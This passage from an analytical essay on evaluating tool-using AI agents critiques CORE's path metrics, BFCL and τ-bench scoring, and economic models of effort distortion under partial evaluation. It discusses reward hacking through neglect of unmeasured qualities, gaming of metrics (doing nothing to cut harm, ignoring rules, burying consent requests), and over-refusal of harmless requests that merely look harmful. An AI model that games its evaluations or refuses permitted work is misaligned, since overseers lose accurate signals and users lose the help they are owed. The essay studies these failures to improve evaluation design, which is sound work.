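Path Correctness is less dependable for comparing bad runs. Six calls that are all wrong need six substitutions, which gives 1 − 12/18 = 0.333, twice the score of the rover that made one correct call and stopped. The six wrong calls also get an Efficiency of 1, because the golden path also has six calls. *CostBench* (2025), a test of whether agents find the cheapest plan, divides the edit distance by the length of the longer path instead, which gives the wholly wrong run a similarity of zero and the stopped rover one sixth. Michelakis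 and colleagues prove that their version has the useful property of being a true mathematical distance, but it makes middling scores hard to interpret, since a Path Correctness of 0.4 is only a little above the 0.333 for a run of the right length with every call wrong.

### Eight small models in simulated worlds

Michelakis and colleagues tested eight language models in simulated worlds such as a farm, a robotic arm, a file system and a bank (14 worlds according to their text, 15 in their results). Each task had a starting state, a manually verified automaton and a set of golden paths. They focused on small models because they were interested in agents that run on robots and other devices with limited computing power. Much stronger models now exist, so the results are more useful as a test of the metrics than as a guide to what agents can do now.

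For comparison, they scored the same tasks with two checks from a widely used benchmark, *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025). The state check tests whether the final state is correct, and the response check tests whether the agent's calls include the minimum needed to produce the requested answer. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *CAREFUL-Bench*, read the code that BFCL uses to score longer conversations. They found that extra calls don't lower the score as long as the final state and the required results are right, and that the code's check on the order of calls is switched off.

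| Model | Harmful calls | Harmful calls per run | Average length | Path Correctness | Efficiency | BFCL state check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 124 | 1.39 | 4.3 | 0.812 | 0.748 | 79.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 189 | 2.05 | 5.0 | 0.715 | 0.675 | 71.7% |
| Qwen3-8b | 111 | 1.25 | 4.4 | 0.744 | 0.591 | 80.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7b | 143 | 1.68 | 5.4 | 0.642 | 0.525 | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6b | 157 | 1.78 | 4.5 | 0.585 | 0.446 | 67.4% |
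| Qwen2.5-7b | 252 | 4.13 | 12.4 | 0.460 | 0.291 | 68.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3b | 377 | 5.71 | 11.3 | 0.346 | 0.277 | 49.2% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5b | 50 | 0.72 | 1.9 | 0.508 | 0.258 | 49.3% |

GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7b were less than four percentage points apart on the state check, and Qwen2.5-7b scored slightly higher on the response check, at 76.7% against 72.8%. Yet Qwen2.5-7b made twice as many harmful calls per run and had less than half the Efficiency. A buyer who looked only at BFCL would have had little reason to prefer one model over the other.

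The smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5b, often stopped early, so its runs averaged 1.9 calls. It passed the response check only 15.9% of the time. It also made the fewest harmful calls, 50 in total, and would have ranked as the safest model by that count alone. Its Prefix Criticality, 0.726, was the lowest of the eight models because any harmful call in such a short run comes near the start.

A rate would have been more informative than a count. Michelakis and colleagues define the Harmful-Call Rate but tabulate only totals and averages per run. Dividing harmful calls per run by average run length gives a rough substitute of 0.38 for Qwen2.5-0.5b, compared with 0.28 for Qwen3-8b and 0.32 for o4-mini. On this estimate, Qwen2.5-0.5b made the fewest harmful calls but was more likely than the other two to make one at any given step. The totals also cover different numbers of runs, with about 60 to 90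 valid runs per model, judging by the averages.

Qwen2.5-0.5b was not last on Path Correctness either. It scored above both larger Qwen2.5 models, whose long, error-filled runs needed many deletions.

Final-state and path results differed most in a world called Legal Compliance, where agents check statements against a policy and then approve or flag them. All runs there passed the state check, but Path Correctness averaged 0.41 and agents made about three harmful calls per run. Michelakis and colleagues describe one failure in which the agent had to check whether the terms of service included a rule against fraud and, if so, enforce it. The agent enforced the rule without checking, and the final state was right because the rule happened to be there.

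That 100% may reflect the check more than the agents. The state check in this world was probably very easy to satisfy, since even the model that averaged fewer than two calls a run passed every time. BFCL's own response check was stricter, at 43.6%. The case against relying on the final state is strong here, but a reader with both BFCL results would already have known something was wrong.

In other worlds the agents failed on every measure. On the farm, only 20% of runs passed the state check, and Path Correctness averaged 0.425. That procedural score is almost the same as in Legal Compliance, so the final-state result is needed to tell these two very different situations apart.

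### Permitted, harmful and damaging

CORE defines a call as harmful if the automaton has no transition for it in the current state, regardless of what the call does. Sending the same message twice counts as harm, and so does writing a log entry too soon.

One omission can produce a series of harmful calls. Suppose the rover skips the unlock call but makes the other five calls correctly. The automaton stays in its starting state, where none of those five calls is permitted, so the harm rate is 1 and Prefix Criticality is 0. Path Correctness is still 0.833, because a single insertion would repair the sequence. In a similar example from Michelakis and colleagues, a robotic arm skips opening its gripper and the count of harmful calls is three, which does not mean that the arm performed three dangerous acts.

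Damage can also go unrecorded. A harmful call leaves the automaton's state unchanged even though it may change the world. If the rover actually opens the wrong valve, water runs onto the wrong plant, and later scores depend on a state that no longer matches the field.

Kovalenko and Redchych define harm by an action's effect instead. They ran each of the 128 functions in BFCL's simulated services and compared the state before and after, which showed that 79 only read and 49 write. They call a write destructive if its effect reaches a third party or cannot be undone, as with deleting data, sending messages or moving money. Deciding which writes were destructive took judgement. Two people and two language models labelled the functions separately, and their agreement on the 49 writes was good but not complete (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).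 The labellers disagreed, for example, over whether overwriting a file amounts to deleting it and whether filing a support ticket reaches another person. A function counted as destructive if any of the four labelled it so, which gave 24 destructive functions.

Defining harm by effect counts a payment that the user asked for, and defining it by broken rules counts a premature log entry that hurts nobody. Kovalenko and Redchych address the first problem by combining the two definitions. Their scoring penalises destructive calls beyond those in the reference solution, so it penalises a second payment but not the requested one. For a shop or a bank, this is probably closer to what people mean by harm than the Harmful-Call Rate is, but an evaluator can compute the rate from the automaton alone, without judging what each function does.

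The timing of a mistake also doesn't determine its severity. The rover that opens the wrong valve at the end has a Prefix Criticality of 0.992, though it waters the wrong plant just as much as if it had made the mistake early. In many tasks the last call sends the money or deletes the account. Raising the base to 0.9 spreads the weight more evenly and changes the scores to 0.808 for the early mistake and 0.898 for the late one. The choice of base therefore matters a good deal, and the worked examples in CORE use two different bases, 0.5 and 0.25.

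### Valid routes that the references leave out

The metrics are reliable only if the automaton includes every acceptable route. Suppose the rover opens the valve before it scans, and the farmer doesn't mind. If the automaton leaves out this route, opening the valve counts as harmful. The scan that follows does not, but watering and logging do, because in the automaton the valve is still closed. A good run therefore gets a harm rate of 0.5 and a Path Correctness of 0.714.

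Michelakis and colleagues offer a partial repair, which they call harm-local refinement. It builds extra reference paths from the agent's own run:

1. The evaluator condenses the run and marks the harmful calls.
2. At each harmful call it either deletes the call or replaces it with a read that is legal at that point.
3. If the repaired path ends in a state that lies on a golden path, the evaluator adds the rest of that golden path. If not, it keeps the repaired path as it is.
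4. It recalculates Path Correctness against the repaired paths.

In the paper's example, the golden path is A, B, C and the agent's path is A, B, X, C, where X is harmful and B is also a legal read at that point. The agent scores 0.75 against the golden path and 0.778 against the repaired path A, B, B, C. Its path is one edit away from each, so the score rises only because the repaired path is longer.

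The repair works best when the automaton permits a route that is missing from the list of golden paths. The run then contains no harmful calls, becomes its own reference and scores 1. The repair helps much less when the automaton lacks the route, because the evaluator still treats the valid step as a fault to delete or replace. The repair also leaves both harm metrics unchanged. Read literally, the third step is too lenient, since an agent that makes only permitted calls but reaches a state off every golden path and gives up there would also match its own path perfectly.

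In the experiment, the repair made a large difference in some worlds and almost none in others. Average Path Correctness rose from 0.573 to 0.814 in a world of desktop applications, but only from 0.425 to 0.426 on the farm. These figures do not show how many of the penalised runs were valid.

Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, give some idea of how often this happens. They studied agents that fix software faults, and merged at least five successful runs of each task into a branching map of known solutions instead of writing references by hand. Their scoring flagged 122 of 1,136 successful runs as having a weak process. When they sorted the 122 by cause, 15 (about one in eight) were valid solutions that took a different approach. They also found a trade-off in the number of runs to merge. Merging only two gives a precise map that may penalise valid strategies it does not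 contain, but merging many makes the map more permissive.

*Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does without reference paths. It checks only whether each call can run, given the tool's required format, its preconditions and the results of earlier calls, so any sequence of workable calls gets full credit. One of its scores is the share of the run that came before the first invalid call. If an agent tries to delete a contact using a phone number where the tool needs an ID, then looks up the ID and deletes the contact, the task succeeds but this score is 0 because the first call failed.

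They applied it to stronger models than CORE did. On 200 BFCL tasks, an agent built on GPT-5.4 that followed an unchecked plan succeeded 94% of the time, but only 47% of its runs were free of invalid calls. When a second step checked the plan before the agent acted, success stayed at 94% and the share of runs without invalid calls rose to 94%. So larger models, too, can complete tasks while making invalid calls along the way.

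Rezaeian and colleagues also handle idle agents more sensibly. They count a run with no calls as a single action, which is valid only if the task can be completed without tools. The weakness of their approach is that it checks whether a call can run, not whether it is permitted. If the rover opens the wrong valve, the call is still executable and the score stays at 1.

*Beyond the Final Answer* (2025) also avoids reference paths. It asks a language model which pieces of the gathered evidence the agent needed for its answer and counts the rest as waste. Evaluators do not have to list every valid path, but the score depends on that model's judgement.

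### A yardstick that moves

CORE's Efficiency score can rise when an agent makes a pointless extra call. Michelakis and colleagues describe Efficiency as a comparison with the shortest valid way of doing the task, but the formula uses the longest golden path that fits within the agent's number of calls. The two are the same for the rover, which has only one golden path. If a task has golden paths of six and nine calls, however, an agent that makes eight calls scores 6/8, or 0.75. Adding a pointless ninth call raises the score to 1, because the nine-call path becomes the reference.

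*DetourBench* (2026) criticises the measure for this shifting reference and for being undefined on short runs. Its tasks are small enough for a program to search completely and prove the minimum number of calls each one needs. A successful run scores that minimum divided by the number of calls it made, so the two agents above would score 0.75 and 0.67. The ratio is undefined for failed runs, so six wrong calls cannot get the perfect mark that CORE gives them. If a failed run could still have succeeded, the program calculates how many more calls the agent would have needed and uses that number to score its progress and wasted calls. The rover that stopped after unlocking still had five of its six calls to make, so its progress would be one sixth and it would have no wasted calls. A rover that made six wrong calls and changed nothing would still need all six correct calls, so its progress would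 be zero and it would have six wasted calls.

*DetourBench* also measures the rate of invalid and repeated calls, but leaves it undefined for failed runs because stopping early can make the rate misleadingly low. The same precaution would have kept Qwen2.5-0.5b from looking safe. Even in successful runs, a model with a low rate can be inefficient. In one task that all five models always solved, neither the most nor the least efficient model made any repeated or invalid calls, but the most efficient averaged 17.0 calls and the least efficient averaged 21.7 because it took legal steps that it did not need.

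A fixed minimum also has drawbacks. It requires a task that a program can search exhaustively, and few real tasks allow that. The program also has complete information about the task from the start, while an agent facing several similar-looking records may have to open more than one to find the right one. The score therefore counts some reasonable exploration as waste.

### Recalculating the worked examples

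Michelakis and colleagues illustrate the advantages of CORE with three failed runs. Not all of the printed scores follow from the formulas.

| Run | Score | Printed | By the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforces a rule without checking it | Path Correctness | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| | Composite | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| | Efficiency | 0.0 | undefined |
| Sends one message three times | Path Correctness | 0.50 | 0.33 |
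| | Prefix Criticality | 0.571 | 0.571 |
| | Efficiency | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Picks up a box without opening the gripper | Path Correctness | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| | Composite | 0.917 | 0.917 |
| | Prefix Criticality | 0.938 | 0.938 |

For the repeated message, the golden path has one call and the agent made three. Matching them takes two deletions, so the score should be 1 − 4/(3 + 1 + 2) = 0.33. Harm-local refinement produces the printed 0.50. If two legal reads replace the second and third messages, the reference has three calls and the score is 1 − 4/(3 + 3 + 2) = 0.50. The example therefore seems to report the refined metric under the original metric's name.

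The first run suggests a more serious error. Only one of the agent's calls matches the reference, so τ⁺ should be 0.5 and the composite 0.50. The printed composite is 0.25, which is the result if τ⁺ is 0. Efficiency also appears as 0, but it should be undefined because the agent made one call where the golden path has two. If the software behind the main results treats short runs the same way, it has lowered the averages of any model that tends to stop early. The results for Qwen2.5-0.5b are consistent with this. Its composite of 0.405 and Path Correctness of 0.508 imply an average τ⁺ of about 0.3. An average that low is hard to reach with runs of about two calls if those with too few matches get 0.5.

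Even when applied correctly, the composite works poorly for very short tasks. If a task needs only one call, a perfect run has no pairs of calls to compare, so its τ⁺ is 0.5 and its composite score cannot exceed 0.75. In the Communication world, where tasks include sending a single message, the composite averaged 0.530 although Path Correctness was 0.726. Michelakis and colleagues attribute the gap to redundant messages and unstable ordering, but part of it may come from the formula.

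### One mistake in five scores

Michelakis and colleagues call their metrics complementary and argue that together they detect every failure that a sequence of calls can produce, relative to the automaton. The claim assumes, among other things, that reads have no side effects and that every call uses about the same resources. It is plausible within those limits. The redundant scans show up only in Efficiency, and only Prefix Criticality separates the early valve from the late one.

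But the five scores overlap heavily. Opening the wrong valve first worsens all of them, because the extra call lengthens the raw path, adds an edit to the condensed path and counts as harmful. A reader might take this one mistake by the rover for five separate problems. An error in the automaton also affects several scores at once. When the automaton lacks a valid route, Path Correctness, the composite and both harm metrics all get worse, and their agreement is no evidence that the agent did anything wrong.

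None of the five metrics directly measures whether the agent finished the task. A rover that opens a wrong valve and then waters the right plant has a Path Correctness of 0.857. A rover that makes five of the six calls but never waters the plant still scores 0.833.

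## The argument for reporting different metrics together

In CORE's experiments, the model that made the fewest harmful calls was the one that often stopped early, and its poor results on another check gave it away. People who recommend reporting several metrics expect this to happen in general, so that a weakness missing from one number appears in another. Their reasoning has five steps:

1. The goal has several parts.
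2. No single metric covers all of them.
3. Pressure on one metric draws effort away from the parts it leaves out.
4. Metrics on the neglected parts expose this loss or reverse it.
5. Evaluators should therefore report metrics on the different parts together.

Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, make this case for AI in general. They recommend a "slate of metrics" and advise against reducing it to a single score. A technology company's hiring rate for under-represented groups, for example, means little without its promotion and retention rates. They also cite the management scholar Andrew Likierman, who argued that gaming several metrics at once is much harder than gaming one. The law firm Clifford Chance used to base bonuses on billable hours alone, but switched to seven criteria, including quality of work, integrity and mentoring. Thomas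 and Uminsky don't report whether lawyers gamed the new system less, so the example doesn't show that using several metrics reduces gaming.

They also don't think a slate of metrics is enough. Nobody can predict every problem users will have, so they want evaluators to combine numbers with qualitative accounts and to involve the people the system affects. For the online shop, that would mean reading some refund conversations and asking customers what good service is.

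### Several parts, one score

A shop owner might object that profit is the only goal, and that correct refunds and polite explanations are only means to it. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) explores a related idea from economics. When a contract can't cover every duty, an owner can sometimes do best by selling the firm to the person who runs it, who then has a reason to care about everything that affects its value. The equivalent for an AI system is a reward tied to the broad results of its work. For example, a system that tags photographs for a social network might earn rewards for the network's size, its advertising revenue and the absence of bad publicity.

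That proposal already uses several measures, which suggests that a single sufficient one is hard to find. Profit is also a slow and noisy measure of how well a single refund conversation went, since a customer who feels cheated may take months to leave. It also leaves out some of the shop's obligations, such as obeying the law even when breaking it would be profitable.

The number of parts in the goal is partly a matter of choice. One evaluator may count checking a customer's identity and asking for consent as two parts, and another may count them as one. The argument holds for any number of parts, as long as the score leaves out something that matters.

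Combining every requirement into one score can hide which ones an agent failed. τ-bench partly does this by multiplying a check on the database by a check on the agent's messages, and the shop could add a third factor for consent. An agent that refunds the wrong card and an agent that doesn't ask for consent would then both score 0, although the shop would need different repairs for each. Once a program has computed the factors, reporting them separately takes almost no extra work. The evaluator can still decide afterwards whether to combine them, and with what weights or minimum standards.

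### How pressure moves effort

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) developed economists' standard model of how pressure on one task affects others. They used it to explain employment contracts, and one of their examples is the dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking in order to teach the basic skills tested.

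In the model, a worker divides effort among several tasks and bears a private cost that depends on all of them. The employer can't observe the effort, only imperfect signals of some of the results, and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for each signal. The best bonus depends on how the tasks interact. As *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) summarises the distinction, two tasks are substitutes if effort on one makes further effort on the other more costly, and complements if it makes it less costly. (This describes tasks, and is different from calling metrics complementary.)

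Suppose the tests measure basic skills perfectly and nobody can measure thinking skills. If the teacher is to do some of both, the best bonus for basic skills is

bonus = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on basic skills and thinking skills, respectively. C₁₂ is the amount by which effort on one raises the marginal cost of the other, and C₂₂ is the rate at which the marginal cost of teaching thinking skills rises as the teacher does more of it. If B₁ and B₂ are both 1 and the ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.5, the best bonus is 0.5, half of what the basic skills are worth. If the two kinds of teaching help each other, so that the ratio is −0.5, the best bonus rises to 1.5.

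Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a homeowner who hires a contractor for a remodel and can measure punctuality but not attention to detail. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, the owner should pay a fixed fee with no bonus for punctuality, because any such bonus would draw all of the contractor's effort to speed. This result assumes that the contractor is willing to do some careful work without a bonus.

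Real organisations show the same pattern. Thomas and Uminsky recount how England's health service set targets for emergency department waiting times in the 2000s, and some hospitals cancelled scheduled operations to move staff to the emergency department. The waiting-time figures didn't include the patients with cancelled operations.

An AI agent receives no wage and doesn't get tired, so it is fair to doubt whether a theory of employment applies to it. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt the theory with four basic assumptions:

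- The quality of the agent's work has at least two dimensions.
- The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than the work has.
- The agent's behaviour responds to the evaluation.
- The agent has limited resources, such as computation, to divide among the dimensions.

They also assume that each quality depends only on the effort the agent spends on it, with diminishing returns, and that the agent behaves as if it were maximising a weighted sum of the qualities. It need not actually calculate such a sum. The weight on each quality is

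- measured quality: λ × r + (1 − λ) × w
- unmeasured quality: (1 − λ) × w

Here w is the true value of the quality and r is the reward the evaluation gives it. λ, which is unrelated to the λ in CORE's composite score, is how much the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. The rest of its behaviour follows the true goal, which the agent has partly absorbed. Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing how an agent behaves with and without evaluation.

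These assumptions imply that an unmeasured quality never gets more effort than it would in the ideal allocation, and that the total value of the work always falls short of the ideal. This shortfall occurs even if the agent doesn't cheat or intend harm. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluation, accordingly lists under-investment in unmeasured qualities as a separate kind of reward hacking and warns against grouping it with tricks such as exploiting visible tests.

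### A refund agent with three qualities

A small example shows what the model implies for adding a metric. Suppose a refund agent's work has three equally valuable qualities: the refund is correct, the customer has consented to it, and the explanation is clear. Each quality equals the square root of the effort the agent spends on it, and the agent has a total of 1 unit of effort. The evaluation drives 80% of the agent's behaviour (λ = 0.8) and rewards each measured quality at its true weight of 1. A measured quality then has a weight of 0.8 + 0.2 = 1, and an unmeasured one 0.2.

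The agent maximises its weighted sum when a little more effort on any of the three qualities would raise the sum by the same amount. Because the sum uses square roots of effort, the agent should divide its effort in proportion to the squares of the weights. If evaluators measure only correctness, the squared weights are 1, 0.04 and 0.04, so correctness gets 1/1.08 = 0.926 of the effort and the other two get 0.037 each.

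| What evaluators measure | Effort on correctness | Effort on consent | Effort on clarity | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.926 | 0.037 | 0.037 | 1.35 |
| Correctness and consent | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.020 | 1.54 |
| All three | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.73 |
| Nothing | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.73 |

Measuring consent as well as correctness raises the total value from 1.35 to 1.54, almost halfway to the ideal of 1.73. Most of the effort that goes to consent is moved from correctness, which had far more than it needed. But effort on clarity, which nobody measures, also falls, from 0.037 to 0.020, and the quality of the explanations drops from 0.19 to 0.14. Adding a metric can therefore improve the agent's work as a whole while making an unmeasured part of it worse. Someone who looked only at the two reported metrics would see a large improvement in consent but wouldn't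 see that the explanations had got worse.

Overall improvement isn't guaranteed either. If a clear explanation were worth three times as much as each of the other qualities, measuring consent would lower the total value from 2.54 to 2.47. Evaluators should therefore consider whether the most important quality is still unmeasured before they add a metric that is merely convenient.

In the last row, measuring nothing produces the ideal result. The agent in the model has a fixed amount of effort and some concern for the true goal, so without an evaluation nothing distorts its choices. The contractor's fixed fee works for the same reason. But real agents get much of their ability from training against some form of evaluation, and the model leaves out this benefit. We can therefore use it to study how evaluation distorts effort, but not to decide how much evaluation is worth having.

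Wang and Huang also propose a way to predict which qualities an agent will neglect. They divide the weight that drives the agent by the true weight and call the result a distortion index. The index correctly ranks equally valuable qualities like these by the effort they will get. They also state that a measured quality gets too little effort whenever its reward is below its true weight, but the example contradicts this. If evaluators measure only correctness and reward it at half its true weight, its index is 0.6, yet it still gets 82% of the effort. The index is useful for comparing qualities, but a value below 1 doesn't by itself indicate neglect.

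### Supporting qualities and growing effort

The example makes the qualities compete for a fixed supply of effort. Neither condition always holds.

Some qualities support each other. An agent that reads the order carefully is more likely to refund the right amount and to explain the refund well, so pressure to be correct may also improve its explanations. Wang and Huang accept that this weakens the distortion, but argue that some under-investment remains unless the unmeasured qualities follow the measured ones perfectly. If clarity follows correctness closely, a separate metric for clarity adds little, and a shop would do better to measure a quality that doesn't improve with correctness.

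The total supply of effort can also grow, because an agent can often reason for longer or make more tool calls. Better training may also let it achieve more with the same effort. To keep the effort spent on clarity at 0.037 units after evaluators begin to measure consent, the total supply would have to grow from 1 to about 1.89. That is possible for an agent with a large computing budget, but less likely if the developer also rewards short runs that use little compute. An efficiency metric can therefore intensify the competition for effort among the other qualities.

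*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) makes different assumptions from the refund example and reaches a much worse outcome. It models an agent that gives no weight to anything outside its instructions. In one example, a website's operators want advertising revenue, high-quality engagement, varied content and a healthy community, but can give their recommendation system only two of these goals to maximise. Whichever two they choose, the total value eventually falls below its starting point, because the system keeps taking resources from the other two.

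They prove that rewarding any fixed, incomplete set of attributes eventually leads to arbitrarily bad outcomes under two main conditions. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one unrewarded attribute must be able to fall very low. The loss in the refund example is limited because no quality can fall below zero and the agent still gives some weight to all of them.

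This is a serious objection to choosing several metrics once and relying on them indefinitely. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose changing what the agent maximises repeatedly. People reward the attributes that currently matter most, and switch before the gains run out. This is guaranteed to work only if the agent lowers unrewarded attributes solely to improve the rewarded ones, and people can react faster than the agent changes the world.

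### Exposing a loss and reversing it

A metric can expose neglect without correcting it. If the shop measures consent but nobody trains or selects agents by the result, the report will show a consent quality of 0.19 next to a correctness quality of 0.96, but the agent in the example will still spend 0.037 of its effort on consent. In the model, the gain from 1.35 to 1.54 appears only when the new metric influences the agent.

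The metric then becomes a target, which encourages gaming. If the shop counts how often the agent asks for consent, the agent could bury the question in a long message that few customers read. Manheim warns that each added measure requires working out how people could game it. Adding metrics may also be unwise if the same trick defeats all of them. Testing pupils in more subjects doesn't help if they cheat on every test, and it takes up more class time.

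Manheim still thinks it is often necessary to use a variety of metrics. If a school's score is half reading and half arithmetic, science and art have zero weight, and adding even crude measures of them reduces the pressure on the school to drop those subjects. The benefit depends on whether the metrics fail in different ways.

### A test for complementary metrics

Metrics are complementary when an easy way of raising one lowers another or can be detected from it. An evaluator can check this by finding the easiest way to maximise each metric, then seeing which of the other metrics that strategy fails. Manheim recommends a similar exercise called "pre-gaming", in which designers imagine how people could exploit a metric before adopting it.

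| Metric | Cheapest way to maximise it | Metric that the strategy fails |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Flag everything | Precision |
| Precision | Flag only the most obvious case | Recall |
| Refusal of harmful requests | Refuse everything | Helpfulness |
| Helpfulness | Do whatever the user asks | Refusal of harmful requests |
| Low harm rate | Do nothing | Task completion |
| Task completion | Ignore any rule that gets in the way | Harm rate |

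Recall and precision apply to any agent that has to pick out certain cases, and an agent can score perfectly on one while doing very badly on the other. Suppose a shop receives 1,000 refund requests, 50 of them fraudulent, and an agent flags those it suspects. Recall is the share of the fraudulent requests that it flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are right. An agent that flags all 1,000 requests has a recall of 100% and a precision of 5%. An agent that flags only the single most obvious fraudulent request has a precision of 100% and a recall of 2%.

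Pairing precision with accuracy works less well, because both can be high when the agent misses most frauds. Accuracy is the share of all requests that the agent classifies correctly. The agent that flags one blatant fraud misses 49 of the 50 frauds, but it still has perfect precision and an accuracy of 95.1%, since it classifies 951 of the 1,000 requests correctly.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a similar problem with web search. If evaluators test only whether an agent searches when it should, they may end up with one that searches for almost everything. Anthropic therefore tested both questions that need a search, such as the weather, and questions that the model should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. Getting the balance right took many rounds of changes to the instructions and the tests.

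Tests of refusal and helpfulness need the same care in choosing cases. An agent can pass every test with a harmful request by refusing everything, or every test with a harmless request by obeying everything. Using both sets of tests exposes these strategies, but if all the harmful requests contain violent words and none of the harmless ones do, an agent can still pass by refusing any request that contains such a word. It would then refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program. To expose this strategy, the tests need some harmless requests that look harmful and some harmful requests that look innocent.

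Task completion seems an obvious metric to report with harm rate, because an agent that avoids harm by doing nothing should also complete nothing. This is nearly true on τ-bench's retail tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that an empty trajectory passes 5 of the 115 tasks (about 4%), because those tasks require no change to the database and no particular answer.

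On the airline tasks, by contrast, *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent that returned empty responses succeeded 38% of the time, more often than an agent built on GPT-4o. Many of these tasks contain a request that the agent should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so an agent that does nothing leaves the database in the correct final state. A buyer who compared the two agents by harm rate and success rate would have found the idle one at least as good on both.

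The two metrics have the same names on the retail and airline tasks, but they complement each other only on the retail tasks. Evaluators therefore have to run the test on the actual tasks and scoring program. An easy first step would be to report the score of an agent that does nothing. The airline benchmark could also check whether the agent looked up the ticket and told the customer why it could not be changed.

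The test is only as good as the search for low-effort ways to game the metrics. An evaluator may miss one that an agent could find under training pressure, though automated tools such as BenchJack can widen the search. A pair of metrics can also pass the test and still be gamed by a strategy that takes more effort. Requiring that effort is still useful, because it reduces what an agent gains by gaming both metrics instead of doing the task.

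### Reasons to report less

Some readers may accept that metrics can expose neglected qualities but doubt that evaluators should report many of them. Metrics based on the agent's steps can penalise valid approaches, as CORE's reference paths showed. Anthropic therefore advises against checking for a specific sequence of tool calls and often prefers to grade what the agent produced. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* also recommends avoiding rigid sequences for complex tasks.

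This is a good objection to scoring agents against one exact path, but a weaker one to checking the path at all. Anthropic's example evaluation of a refund agent requires it to verify the customer's identity, keep the refund to $100 or less and send a confirmation. It also checks that the refund went through, limits the conversation to ten turns and uses a language model to judge whether the agent showed empathy. These checks don't fix the order of every step, so a shop can enforce the few rules that matter and let the agent choose the rest of its path.

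Even several metrics together can miss what is unusual about a particular attempt. Anthropic describes an airline task that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed as written because it found a loophole in the policy that gave the user a better result than the expected solution. Whether that is excellent service or an abuse of the rules depends on what the airline wants, and adding more metrics would not settle it. Thomas and Uminsky's advice to read individual cases is most useful for attempts like this one.

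Holmstrom and Milgrom's work suggests two other remedies. The first is to remove pressure instead of adding measures, as the contractor's fixed fee does. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* applies this idea to self-driving cars, where a strong reward for speed may reduce cooperative driving, which is much harder to reward. A weaker reward for speed could then produce better driving overall. The second remedy is to divide the work, since Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. Similarly, a shop could have one agent issue refunds under strict scoring and another talk to customers under lighter pressure.

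Both remedies are compatible with joint reporting. A shop that puts less pressure on its success rate still needs to see whether the explanations have improved, and it can report a metric without rewarding it.

### Whether more tools make full coverage impossible

Wang and Huang argue that evaluation must fall further and further behind as agents gain tools. Each tool brings at least one quality to measure, namely whether the agent uses it properly. Pairs of tools bring more, because an agent can use two tools correctly and still combine them badly. In the online shop, for example, an agent could process a valid return and a valid exchange but break the rule that allows only one of them per order. With T tools, the number of qualities is at least

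N = T + α × T(T − 1)/2

where α is the share of pairs that interact in some meaningful way.

If every pair of tools interacts, there are 15 qualities to evaluate with 5 tools, 55 with 10 and 1,275 with 50. An evaluation team that can run three checks per tool would cover all the qualities at 5 tools, 55% at 10 and 12% at 50. Wang and Huang prove that coverage approaches zero as tools are added if the evaluation budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. They conclude that the resulting distortion grows without bound.

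The arithmetic is right, but it depends on α staying constant. When a shop adds a weather tool, that tool doesn't interact with every refund tool. If each tool interacts with at most five others, the number of qualities is at most 3.5 times the number of tools, so a budget that grows in proportion to the number of tools can keep up. However, some problems may appear only when three or more tools interact, and counting pairs leaves these out.

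One check can also cover many interactions. τ-bench compares databases, which catches the forbidden combination of a return and an exchange, along with many others that nobody had to list. Wang and Huang anticipate this objection. They reply that an evaluator with a single score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback, however complex the evaluator is inside. But their own model adds all the rewards into one total, and if that total responded to every quality at its true weight, the agent would divide its effort ideally. A single number can therefore cover every quality, though it makes it hard to tell which one is low. In practice, nobody knows how to build a score that responds correctly to every quality.

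The step from low coverage to growing harm is the weakest part of the argument. Wang and Huang treat the loss as always rising with the share of unmeasured qualities, which doesn't follow from their earlier proof. In the refund example, the loss can fall as that share rises. If evaluators measure one quality and the total number of equally valuable qualities grows from 10 to 100 to 1,000, the agent achieves 76%, 93% and 99% of the ideal value. Each unmeasured quality has a low weight, but together they outweigh the measured one. The worst case is measuring one quality in six, when the agent achieves about 75% of the ideal value.

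These percentages depend heavily on how much the agent cares about the true goal. If the evaluation drove 99% of the agent's behaviour instead of 80%, the worst case would be about 20% of the ideal, with roughly one quality in a hundred measured. An agent's training may therefore matter as much as the number of checks. The percentages also assume that all qualities are equally valuable, so they are a poor guide to cases where one unmeasured quality is vital.

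Evaluators don't have to run every check on every attempt. Manheim's strategies include randomisation, and an evaluator could test a different random sample of tool combinations each time. An agent that cannot predict the sample has a reason to handle all the combinations well. Sampling makes the score noisier, though, and someone still has to be able to write a check for any combination that might come up.

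Wang and Huang propose an experiment that could help settle the matter. Researchers would give the same model larger and larger sets of tools and measure qualities that the evaluation leaves out. If the argument is right, those qualities should get worse as tools are added. Wang and Huang don't report results from such an experiment.

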